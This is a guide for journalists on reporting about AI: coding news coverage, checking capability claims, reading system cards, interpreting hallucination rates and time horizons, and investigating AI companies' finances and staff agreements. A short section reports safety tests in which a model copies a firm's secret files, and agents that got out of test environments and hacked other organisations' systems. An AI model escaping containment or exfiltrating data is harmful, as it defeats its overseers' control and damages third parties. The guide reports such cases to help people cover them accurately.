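A researcher first has to choose outlets, dates and search terms. A search for "AI" also returns articles about Air India, and Piper and Pearman kept fewer than one in five of the 48,201 articles their search returned. Small samples are easier to read carefully but give less precise estimates. The Virginia Tech thesis *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025) draws on 100 articles from each of three American newspapers. For any one newspaper, a share near 50% is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way.

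The next step is to write a coding scheme, which is a list of categories with rules for doubtful cases. Coders who use a fixed list will miss topics that aren't on it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) instead used software to group millions of articles and posts from 2018 to 2024 by the language they used, and interviewed 57 AI professionals about the topics. One debate they identified was whether AI is a tool or something more like a mind, which a list of risks would miss.

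Suppose an editor codes ten invented stories from one month, by main topic and by who speaks in them.

| Story | Main topic | AI company staff quoted | Others quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Developer releases a model | Launch | 1 | 0 |
| 2. Chatbot comes to a popular phone | Launch | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Hospital reads scans faster with AI | Benefit | 1 | 2 |
| 4. Cloned voice empties a pensioner's account | Immediate harm | 0 | 2 |
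| 5. Developer shrinks its safety team | Company conduct | 1 | 3 |
| 6. Start-up sells a coding agent | Launch | 1 | 0 |
| 7. Researchers explain how people could lose control of AI | Catastrophic risk | 0 | 3 |
| 8. New model gets safeguards against bioweapon requests | Launch | 1 | 0 |
| 9. Bank replaces call-centre staff with AI agents | Immediate harm | 1 | 2 |
| 10. Image generator gets an update | Launch | 1 | 0 |

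Half the stories cover launches, and none of those quotes anyone outside the company. The editor could merge stories 2, 6 and 10 into one roundup and use the time saved to have an outside expert test the safeguards in story 8.

The same table supports two very different figures for industry's influence. AI companies supply 8 of the 20 people quoted (40%), but 8 of the 10 articles quote a company (80%). The Reuters Institute confused these two measures in a press release that said a third of *articles* relied on industry sources. Brennen and colleagues explain that the 33% was a share of individual sources.

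A second person should now code the stories without seeing the first person's answers. Say the second coder files story 8 under catastrophic risk, and story 9 under benefits because the article dwells on shorter waiting times. The coders agree on eight stories out of ten. Some of that would happen by luck, so researchers often use a measure called Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

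If the coders had assigned the same labels at random, they would have agreed about 24% of the time. Alpha is therefore (0.80 − 0.24) ÷ (1 − 0.24), or about 0.74. Researchers usually want 0.8 or more, so the editor should tighten the rules. The two disagreements also double the share of stories labeled catastrophic risk, from one in ten to two in ten.

When a language model does the coding, researchers compare its labels with a sample coded by people. The F1 score combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of true cases it finds. A perfect score is 1. The model scored 0.90 in the six-country study. In the 27-country study, two people coding 1,060 descriptions of harm reached an alpha of 0.97, but the model's F1 score was only 0.60. Allaham and colleagues judged 14.6% of its labels plainly wrong and many other mismatches defensible. They published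 results only for the six of twelve categories that the model recognised well enough.

Human coding involves similar choices. When Fast and Horvitz accepted labels chosen by only one of their three workers, 81% of the paragraphs labelled as military were about military uses. Requiring two votes removed the false alarms but also removed 41% of the genuine cases. They settled on one vote, so some of the 231 mentions of losing control are probably mistakes.

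Even a perfect count of topics doesn't measure accuracy. Story 3 might repeat a false claim about the scans, and story 7 might misstate what the researchers believe, without changing the totals. To decide what share of coverage each topic should get, an editor needs evidence about the harms and benefits themselves, which a count doesn't provide.

### Subjects and places with little coverage

The gap in coverage with the best evidence is over-reliance on AI, including unsafe use and loss of human control over decisions. It belongs to the category that Allaham and colleagues found least often, in 9.3% of articles about harm. Reporters may have trouble finding experts on it. *Brainrot* (2026), a review of research at leading AI conferences and journals, counts only 10 papers on threats to cognitive and mental health, such as addiction and loss of skills, among about 18,000 published in 2025.

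It is easy to misjudge how much coverage environmental harm gets. The six-country study groups it with jobs and inequality in one of the two largest categories, which makes it look well covered. The 27-country study counts it separately and finds it in fewer than 2% of articles about harm.

Coverage of failures of AI systems themselves is harder to assess, and the studies disagree. Such failures appear in about a fifth of American and Israeli articles about harm. But Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, found no recurring topic about them in *The Wall Street Journal* between 2016 and 2025, even though the share of the newspaper's articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% to 7.70%. The difference may be due to how topics were labeled. Peaks in the news that Shen's method classed as "misinformation" mostly came from stories about AI law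 and policy, including companies' voluntary safety commitments, so some reporting on safety may have been counted under another label.

Both studies by Allaham and colleagues leave out Latin America and everything published in languages other than English, such as Hindi and Zulu. There may be excellent coverage there that nobody has counted. The studies also sort articles by where the outlet is based, so they can't show whether a London newspaper ignores the people in Nairobi who label Britain's training data.

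Coverage of the companies is also lopsided. Carma's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation* reports that OpenAI received 22% of company-level AI coverage in 2025 and Anthropic 4%, while Sam Altman received a third of the coverage of AI leaders. The figures end in December 2025, nine months before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic drew more than 100 million views, so Anthropic's share may be much larger now.

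## Checking claims about what AI systems can do

An outlet can cover the right mix of AI stories and still get them wrong. A reporter might repeat a company's exaggerations, or a sceptic's doubts that newer results have made outdated.

### Six steps for checking a claim

The launch announcement for OpenAI's 2026 model *GPT-6 Astra* included a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4. FrontierMath is a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for comparing models) made up of very hard mathematics problems. A reporter could check a claim like this in six steps.

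1. Find the primary document. Here that means the system card and the benchmark's own documentation.

2. Establish what the test measured. A FrontierMath score is the share of problems the model solved, which is no guide to how well it would teach algebra. It also helps to ask which mistakes matter most. CJR's *How to report better on artificial intelligence* gives the example of COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica found in 2016 that it was about equally accurate for Black and white defendants but produced twice as many false positives for Black defendants.

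3. Find out who measured it. Different people may have written the questions, run the model, marked the answers and paid for the work. If the developer did most of this, the story should attribute the score to the developer.

4. Ask what the comparison was. "Better than experts" means little until readers know which experts, and how much time they had. Comparing a model with an employee can give a very different result from comparing it with other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research institute Epoch AI. None met the standard the institute sets for its employees, including the two that top its own index of AI capabilities.

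5. Ask how much people helped. Someone may have chosen the problem, discarded failed attempts or repaired the result. Some studies deliberately measure people and AI together. In a pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model, with help from either Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Fable 5. With Fable 5 they got as far in about 4.4 hours as people with Opus 4.6 did in eight. That is a 1.8-fold speed-up for people with an assistant on a single task, and a headline about what Fable 5 can do alone would misreport it.

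6. Ask an outsider with no stake in the answer. Industry already supplies many of the sources in AI coverage, and the right outsider often isn't an AI researcher at all. The linguist Emily Bender told CJR about a story in which a vendor said its tool would revolutionise mental health care, when the people to ask were those who know how therapy works. *The Dallas Morning News* did consult experts about Social Sentinel, a company that claimed to detect students at risk of self-harm from their social media posts. They said that nobody could reliably predict suicidal thoughts from a single post.

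A reporter with an hour can usually manage the first three steps. The story can then say what remains unchecked.

### How to read a system card

A system card is long, and its summary is the part the company most expects journalists to read. It is better to start with who tested which version of the model, when, and with what access.

METR (2026) contributed a section to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, an Anthropic model, and published it separately with a note on its independence. Anthropic did not pay for the work. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The conclusions date from 23 September, more than six weeks before METR published them, and concern an early version of the model.

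METR judged that version substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It relied mainly on one benchmark task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. It also directed readers to a more recent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had seen much more internal information. A story could fairly say that independent testers found a big improvement only if it added that some of the evidence came from the company.

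Reporters should next compare the model's card with the previous model's. If a score rose, the company may have allowed the new model more tools or more computing time. If a test has disappeared, the reporter should ask why. Scores near the maximum need care too. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so that test can't show how much better the next model is.

### Staged tests and real incidents

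System cards also describe safety tests in which researchers put a model in an invented situation to see what it does. Suppose a card reports that a model copied a firm's secret files. Before writing a headline, a reporter should find out whether the firm and the files existed, what instructions the model had, in how many runs it copied the files, and whether anything left the test computers. If the firm was fictional, the headline should include "in a test". The result can still matter, since developers run these tests to find dangerous behaviour before customers do.

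Some events are both tests and real incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report in December. It would be wrong to call these events "just a test", because other organisations' computers were involved, but describing them as attacks by a model on the loose would leave out the people who set up the tests.

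Gebru and Bender (2026) worry about the second mistake. In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, they argue that the incidents resulted from poor security, and that talk of "rogue models" shifts responsibility from companies to their products. They are right that companies are responsible for their security. But poor security explains how an agent could get out, not why it broke into other systems, and a full account needs to explain both.

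### The eighteen pitfalls

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan (2022) wrote the best-known checklist for AI journalism, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*. They had noticed that many articles misled readers in similar ways, so they analysed more than 50 from *The New York Times*, CNN, the *Financial Times*, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, and sorted the recurring faults into four groups.

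| Group | Pitfalls |
|---|---|
| Flawed comparisons with humans | (1) attributing agency to AI; (2) suggestive images, such as humanoid robots; (3) comparing AI with human intelligence; (4) comparing AI with human skills |
| Exaggerated, incorrect or untestable claims | (5) hyperbole; (6) uncritical comparisons with events such as the industrial revolution; (7) unjustified claims about future progress; (8) false claims about progress so far; (9) misreporting what a study found; (10) grand words for ordinary operations |
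| Uncritical use of interested sources | (11) treating company staff as neutral; (12) reusing publicity terms |
| Missing or weakened limitations | (13) leaving limitations out; (14) playing them down; (15) presenting them as the views of "skeptics"; (16) hiding human labour; (17) giving performance figures without caveats; (18) calling AI an inscrutable black box |

One article can contain most of these pitfalls. In the post that introduced the checklist, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, Kapoor and Narayanan counted 19 problems in a 2019 *New York Times* feature about Bakpax, a product for marking schoolwork. The feature said the system taught itself to score, when it compared pupils' answers with correct answers it already had. The reporter also cited a study as evidence for machine learning, though the study never mentioned machine learning.

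The order in which an article presents facts matters as well as their accuracy. CNN reported in 2019 that AI might diagnose disease as well as medical specialists. The review it was covering had found that fewer than 1% of papers on such tools followed robust reporting practices. An expert told CNN that this was the real story, but the quotation appeared near the end of the article.

Kapoor and Narayanan didn't report how many of the articles had each fault, so an editor can't use the list to judge which faults are most common. Parts of the list are also out of date. They objected to describing AI as acting without human supervision, but this can now be accurate for agents. They warned against comparing AI with human skills because the tools worked only in narrow settings, which is no longer true of the leading models. Their advice on sources, images and the omission of limitations has lasted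 much better.

### Doubts that newer results have overtaken

All eighteen pitfalls are ways of misleading readers, mostly by making AI look better than it is. None covers a reporter who underestimates AI by relying on old evidence. Kapoor and Narayanan's example of an unjustified prediction was the claim in a 2021 *New York Times* article that chatbots would "eventually become truly conversational". They were right that the article gave no evidence, but a prediction without evidence can still come true, and OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after they published the checklist.

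On 22 September 2026, Gebru and Bender argued in *MIT Technology Review* that experts had examined that summer's AI results in mathematics and found them less novel than they seemed. On 24 November, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous claim that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a many-dimensional polyhedron. The mathematician Gil Kalai announced the result under the title *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. The proof also passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every logical step.

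An article in December could still quote Gebru and Bender on the summer's results, but it would mislead readers if it used their essay to describe what AI could do in mathematics by then. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a count published on the forum LessWrong in early December, found that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems had been resolved in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025. It also found no support for another common skeptical claim, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples.

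Other doubts were still well supported that autumn. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. But models were improving even at this kind of task. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

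Before quoting a sceptic, a reporter should find out which models the criticism was about, search for results from the past month, and ask whether the sceptic still holds the view. This takes a few minutes, and a company would expect the same courtesy before a reporter quoted its old test scores.

### What a 59% hallucination rate means

In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. This does not mean that the model gets 59% of questions wrong, though a reader could easily take it that way.

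The figure comes from AA-Omniscience, a test of difficult factual questions. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced it, the test had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Many tests give no penalty for a wrong answer, so a model does best by guessing whenever it is unsure. This one penalises wrong answers more than admissions of ignorance. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right:

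hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + abstentions)

To find the share of all questions that the model gets wrong, a reporter also needs its accuracy. A figure of 60% is plausible because the highest accuracy that Artificial Analysis listed in September 2026 was 67%. If the model's accuracy is 60%, it answers 60 out of 100 questions correctly. It answers 59% of the other 40 wrongly, or about 24, and declines to answer the remaining 16.

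- Wrong answers as a share of all questions: 0.4 × 0.59 = 0.236, or about 24%.
- Wrong answers as a share of the answers it gave: 23.6 ÷ (60 + 23.6) = 0.28, or 28%.

The second figure is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a confident answer. Neither figure applies to everyday use, because the questions are deliberately hard.

A low hallucination rate isn't proof of a knowledgeable model either. The lowest rate on that September list, 1%, belonged to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. It therefore declined nearly every question it could not answer correctly, which is good but doesn't make it a better reference source than the leading models. A model with an accuracy of 20% and a hallucination rate of 35% would get 28% of all questions wrong (0.8 × 0.35), more than GPT-6.2 Astra in the example above, even though Astra's hallucination rate is much higher.

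The rate is most useful alongside accuracy. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. This was a real improvement because the model gave fewer wrong answers without getting fewer questions right. A journalist could accurately write of GPT-6.2 Astra, "When the model did not get a hard question right, it gave a wrong answer 59% of the time and otherwise declined to answer."

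### What a 27-hour time horizon means

In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours. A time horizon measures how long a task would take a human expert if a model can complete it at a given success rate, not how long the model can work unattended.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert, usually by paying skilled people to attempt it. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating human time to the model's chance of success. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The hours therefore measure how difficult a task is. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete,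 so a model might finish in a few hours a task that takes a person 27.

A simple version of the curve is:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here *t* is how long the task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon and *b* sets how steeply the curve falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half for any *b*. Suppose *h* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, a value chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

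| Time the task takes a person | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 hours | 90% |
| 6.75 hours | 80% |
| 27 hours | 50% |
| 108 hours | 20% |

On these assumptions, a company that needs work to be right 80% of the time would have to look at tasks of less than seven hours. One of the original study's main authors wrote for METR (2026) in January that some tasks need a success rate above 98% to be worth automating. A 50% rate can still be valuable when results are quick to check, because the user can keep the successes and throw away the rest.

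The 50% is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The tasks are also mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can mark. METR likens the human times to those of a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, according to the January note. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's trend with OpenAI's figures for its own staff's work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's figures. Naam was testing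 other people's extrapolations of METR's data, so the gap doesn't show that METR measured its own tasks badly, but it is a reason not to apply the horizon to ordinary office work.

The exact number is uncertain too. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR (2026) calculated in March that fitting other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It has since added longer tasks, which should help. The trend is much more certain. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in November and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, although a systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

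News reports often lose these distinctions. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) told readers that AI was "getting twice as good" roughly every seven months. The length of the tasks AI could complete was doubling, and nobody knows whether a model that can do a task twice as long is twice as good. As The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) notes, the chart also doesn't measure how many jobs AI can replace. Most stories could fit in a sentence such as "On a set of mostly software tasks, the best public model has about an even chance of completing one that would take a skilled person 27 hours."

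### The enzyme that Claude found

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. The system's layout resembled that of CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic said Claude had made the find "with only high-level direction from our scientists" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months*, 2026), although people did all the laboratory work.

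Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this account. He told *The New York Times* that the Copenhagen team had been sharing its research with Claude, and that Anthropic's finding matched the team's work. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them. *The Irish Times* (2026) republished the *New York Times* story as *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

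CNN's account, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026), followed on 8 October. In it, Mestre called the result "essentially the same finding" as the team's unpublished work. But Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested.

Many readers would have taken a different complaint from the first headlines. Anadolu Agency's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog*, a Turkish summary of the *Times* story, led with Mestre's suspicion of having trained the AI. A reporter who read only that summary would probably ask Anthropic about training data. After CNN's report, it made more sense to ask who chose this kind of enzyme as the target and what instructions the agents received.

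The announcement contained several claims, and the dispute affects them differently.

- Claude's agents found the system. Mestre's account of having similar results doesn't contradict this, and two groups can find the same thing.
- The system was new. It may have been new to the published literature, but Mestre says the Copenhagen team had been studying it for four years. Dated laboratory records could settle who saw it first.
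- Claude needed only high-level direction. This is the claim that matters most for what AI can do, and outsiders can't check it without the agents' instructions and logs.
- It resembles CRISPR. That describes its layout. Nobody knew its function as of early October, so a headline about a new gene-editing tool would have been wrong.

A denial about training data also wouldn't rule out that Claude learned related facts from published papers, or that Anthropic's scientists chose a promising area for ordinary scientific reasons. A fair story at that point would credit the agents with the search, attribute the account of the Copenhagen team's earlier work to Mestre, and leave open how much the people at Anthropic contributed.

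### Corrections and follow-up

A mistake in the original article needs a correction. A claim that was accurate when published but is now out of date needs a dated update, because calling it a correction would suggest that the reporter made an error. Either way, the note should give the old claim and the new one. A correction to the first numerical example might read: "An earlier version of this article said that GPT-6.2 Astra gets 59% of questions wrong. That figure is the share of wrong answers among questions it did not answer correctly. We have also changed the headline."

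Sources also correct their work, and news articles are rarely updated to match. METR keeps a dated list of changes to its time-horizon page, and the entry for 3 March 2026 records a mistake that had affected its measurements. A newsroom should check such a list before reusing an old chart. Kapoor and Narayanan also noted, at the end of their checklist, that they had corrected one pitfall and changed the example for another.

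Following up on a claim is harder because no announcement prompts it. Epic, a large American health technology company, released a tool for predicting sepsis in 2016, and hundreds of hospitals used it without any independent check. University of Michigan researchers tested it in 2021 and found that it worked much worse than advertised. Stat News then published a series of investigations, and about a year later Epic stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version, as CJR recounts. Any reporter who covered the launch could have asked in 2017 whether anyone outside the company had tested the tool.

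The simplest remedy is to schedule a follow-up when the first story runs. For the enzyme, an editor could check after three months whether anyone had established its function, whether the Copenhagen team had published, and whether Anthropic had released the agents' instructions.

Predictions, including cautious ones, deserve the same treatment. In January 2026 the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours. Ten months before her forecast could be judged, Cotra (2026) told readers in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it looked much too conservative.

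## Investigating the companies and who profits

Anthropic went public in November 2026. Until then, outsiders had to rely on leaks and on what executives chose to tell them to learn what the company owed, what it had promised to spend and whether it made a profit. OpenAI is still private and doesn't plan to list until 2027, according to the Associated Press report *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026). Reporters therefore need different methods for the two companies.

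### Who gains from frontier AI

Founders and employees gain mainly through equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. The news site Vox reported in 2024 that equity often makes up most of an OpenAI employee's expected earnings. That wealth is hard to spend while a company is private, because staff can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale, called a tender offer.

Anthropic's seven founders sold more than 23 million shares in the November offering, according to NPR's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026). At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $1.9 billion, an average of roughly $270 million per founder before tax. The shares they kept are paper wealth, which changes with the market every day, and a story should report it separately from the money they made by selling.

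| Who gains | How | Where a reporter can look |
|---|---|---|
| Founders and staff | Equity, on top of salary | The prospectus, then notices of insiders' share sales |
| Early investors | Shares they bought when the company was worth less | The prospectus's list of large shareholders |
| Cloud companies | Payment for computing, and sometimes shares as well | Their annual reports and the developer's contracts |
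| Chip makers | Sales to cloud companies and developers | Their annual reports |
| Public shareholders | A rise in the share price after they buy | Market prices on the day they bought |

Suppliers can profit even if a developer never does. According to figures in ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, was worth $3.6 trillion when Anthropic went public, about twice Anthropic's value.

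Some cloud companies invest in the AI developers they supply. Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it. Suppose a cloud company invests $10 billion in a developer, which then pays it $8 billion for computing. The cloud company can report $8 billion in sales although the money was originally its own. When a supplier's AI revenue jumps, a reporter should find out how much came from companies it partly owns.

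The large technology companies are also taking a risk. By late October 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count reported in The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI. Fortune reported that month that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026. Chip makers, builders and power companies earn this money now, but the spending pays off for the technology companies only if customers buy enough AI later.

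Returns also differed among public shareholders. Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 and closed their first day at $97.17. Investors who got them at $83 were up 17%, while anyone who bought at the opening price was down about 13%.

### What a prospectus reveals

A company has to publish a prospectus before it sells shares to the public. It contains audited accounts, the main risks to the business, the largest shareholders, executives' pay, deals with insiders and important lawsuits. A private company can keep nearly all of this secret. American investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so executives have reason to be more careful there than in a podcast interview.

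Anthropic disclosed $6.2 billion of debt in its filings, which it called "substantial", and Ortutay notes that it was unprofitable under standard accounting rules. It had also signed leases and other deals committing it to spend $900 billion on computing and infrastructure, including $70 billion in the next 12 months. Anthropic's part of the share sale raised about $79 billion before fees, enough to cover a little over a year of these commitments at the first year's rate, but less than a tenth of the total. These obligations help explain why Anthropic needs to sell a lot of AI even as it warns about the speed of AI development.

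Arithmetic can catch mistakes in this kind of story. NPR reported that Anthropic had raised more than $100 billion, while the Associated Press put the figure at $81 billion. Selling 980 million shares at $83 each would raise $81.3 billion. Before using the higher figure, a reporter would need to find another share sale in the prospectus that accounts for the difference.

Reporters can also confuse the money a company raises with its market value. Anthropic's value of $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading was the share price multiplied by all its shares, most of which nobody had sold. That figure doesn't measure how much money the company had in the bank.

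Listed companies have to publish accounts every quarter, and American executives usually have to report their own share sales within two business days. A reporter can compare those sales with what the same executives were telling the public that week. But financial filings reveal little about how a company handles safety, so reporters need other sources for that. The Next Web, in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, pointed out that a prospectus would never show how such a reorganisation affects the people inside.

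### Court records

Lawsuits can force a private company to hand over emails, diaries and contracts, and its executives to testify under oath. The richest source on OpenAI is the case brought by Elon Musk, who helped found it and says its leaders betrayed its nonprofit mission. According to Ars Technica's *Altman forced to confront claims at OpenAI trial* (2026), Musk spent three days on the witness stand. His side argued that OpenAI's executives had worked with Microsoft to "steal a charity" after persuading him to donate $38 million.

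A court file mixes accusations, evidence and findings, and a reporter has to label each correctly. Musk's complaint is an accusation by the owner of a competing AI company. An email shown at trial is evidence, and only a verdict or ruling is a finding. American law generally protects journalists who report court documents accurately, which makes it tempting to repeat a dramatic accusation without checking it.

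Witnesses have interests too, and readers need to know about them, even though an interest doesn't make a statement false. Twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in the case in April 2025, and one of them, Todor Markov, declared that Sam Altman was "a person of low integrity" who had lied to staff. Fortune (2025) mentioned that Markov now worked at Anthropic in the same sentence that reported his statement.

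Lawyers also choose which lines to quote. In *The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI complained that Musk's filing had picked misleading snippets from co-founder Greg Brockman's private journal. It also set the filing's account of a 2017 conversation beside a longer extract. In the filing, Musk wanted OpenAI to stay "essentially philanthropic", but in the longer extract he discussed turning it into a company. OpenAI chose that extract itself, so the remedy is to read the whole exhibit.

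### Lobbying, campaign money and contracts

American lobbyists file quarterly reports with Congress that anyone can search online. Lobbyists must name the client, the amount spent and the bills or subjects they worked on, but not what they asked for. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating, which revealed far more than a lobbying report could.

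The Federal Election Commission publishes records of political donations. A reporter should search for a company's founders and investors by name, because a search for the company will miss their personal gifts. Super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates, have to name their donors, but a donor may be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. The reporter should also search for groups that campaign for stricter AI laws, since their backers want something from politicians too.

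Government contracts show who buys AI and for what. The US government lists its contracts at USAspending.gov, but the developer's name may not appear if the agency bought the model through a cloud company or reseller. The announced value of a contract is often a maximum. In July 2025 the Defense Department announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, and only later payment records can show how much each company received. A freedom of information request can produce the contract and records of any tests the agency ran before buying. For data centres, local planning files, tax agreements and electricity applications often contain details that neither the developer nor the landlord has announced.

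### Current and former staff

Documents rarely explain why people made a decision, so reporters also need to talk to those who were there. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Fortune (2024) that the company's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish about risk. OpenAI did not respond. If Kokotajlo is right, the company's papers give an incomplete account of risk, so reporters should also ask staff what they wanted to publish but could not.

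General accusations are hard to check. Kokotajlo and others told *The New York Times* in June 2024 that OpenAI was "recklessly racing" to build AI that could do anything a person can. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted how few specifics the group had given. Confidentiality agreements may partly explain why. A reporter can still ask when the company made a decision, who attended the meeting and whether anyone kept a record, and then look for a second witness.

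Anonymous quotations have the same weakness. In April 2026 Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a long investigation of Altman in *The New Yorker*, which Farrow discussed in Decoder's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman's 'unconstrained' relationship with the truth*. In a passage quoted in Zvi's *OpenAI #16*, Altman said he believed that every director who joined after his return had received an oral briefing on the inquiry into his conduct. An unnamed person with direct knowledge called this "an absolute, outright lie". Readers can't tell from that exchange whether any director missed the briefing or, if so, whether Altman knew. A director saying on the record that nobody briefed them would be stronger evidence than the anonymous accusation.

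Advocates sometimes gather such material into one collection. *The OpenAI Files*, which two nonprofit watchdogs compiled in 2025, draws on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts (Nolan, 2025). It is a useful index, but a claim that appears in both the collection and the newspaper article it cites still has only one source.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 two leaders of OpenAI's safety work, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within days of each other, and Leike at first gave no reason. On 17 May, Vox reporter Kelsey Piper explained in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (Piper, 2024) why so few former employees criticised the company. She had seen OpenAI's exit agreement, which banned departing employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from revealing that the ban existed. Those who refused to sign could lose their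 vested equity, which they had already earned and which could be worth millions of dollars.

After publication, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Piper's sources said this was a change of policy. When Piper asked whether it was, a spokesperson answered, "This statement reflects reality." The next day Altman apologised on X for the provision and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have".

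Vox's second article, on 22 May, compared that apology with company documents. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told staff that the team had noticed the problem only about a month earlier. But Kwon had signed a separation letter that gave a departing employee 60 days to sign a release in order to keep vested equity. On 10 April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation documents of the company that held staff equity, and several clauses in them let OpenAI take equity back or stop people from selling it.

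The documents also showed how OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign. In two cases the exit papers expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week, a company representative repeated the deadline. When a second asked for two more weeks, a representative replied that not signing could affect their equity. Another hired a lawyer and refused to sign. OpenAI then changed its threat, and told this former employee that those who didn't sign would be unable to take part in future tender offers. The employee would keep the shares but might be unable to sell them. One of the four employment-law experts Piper consulted called the threat to take back vested equity "egregious and unusual".

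Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause or remembered it a year later. Vox asked how the clauses could have been included without his knowledge, and Kwon apologised for the distress but didn't answer directly. Vox never showed that OpenAI had carried out the threat, so a headline saying that the company took its critics' shares would have been wrong.

OpenAI changed its policy within a week of the first article. It promised former staff, in a memo that CNBC (2024) saw, that everyone would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed, and that it would not enforce the non-disparagement terms. It also dropped those terms from its standard exit papers. It did not release people whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them, so Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described the release as covering a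 majority of past employees. When Vox last updated its article, OpenAI had not promised to stop excluding people from tender offers.

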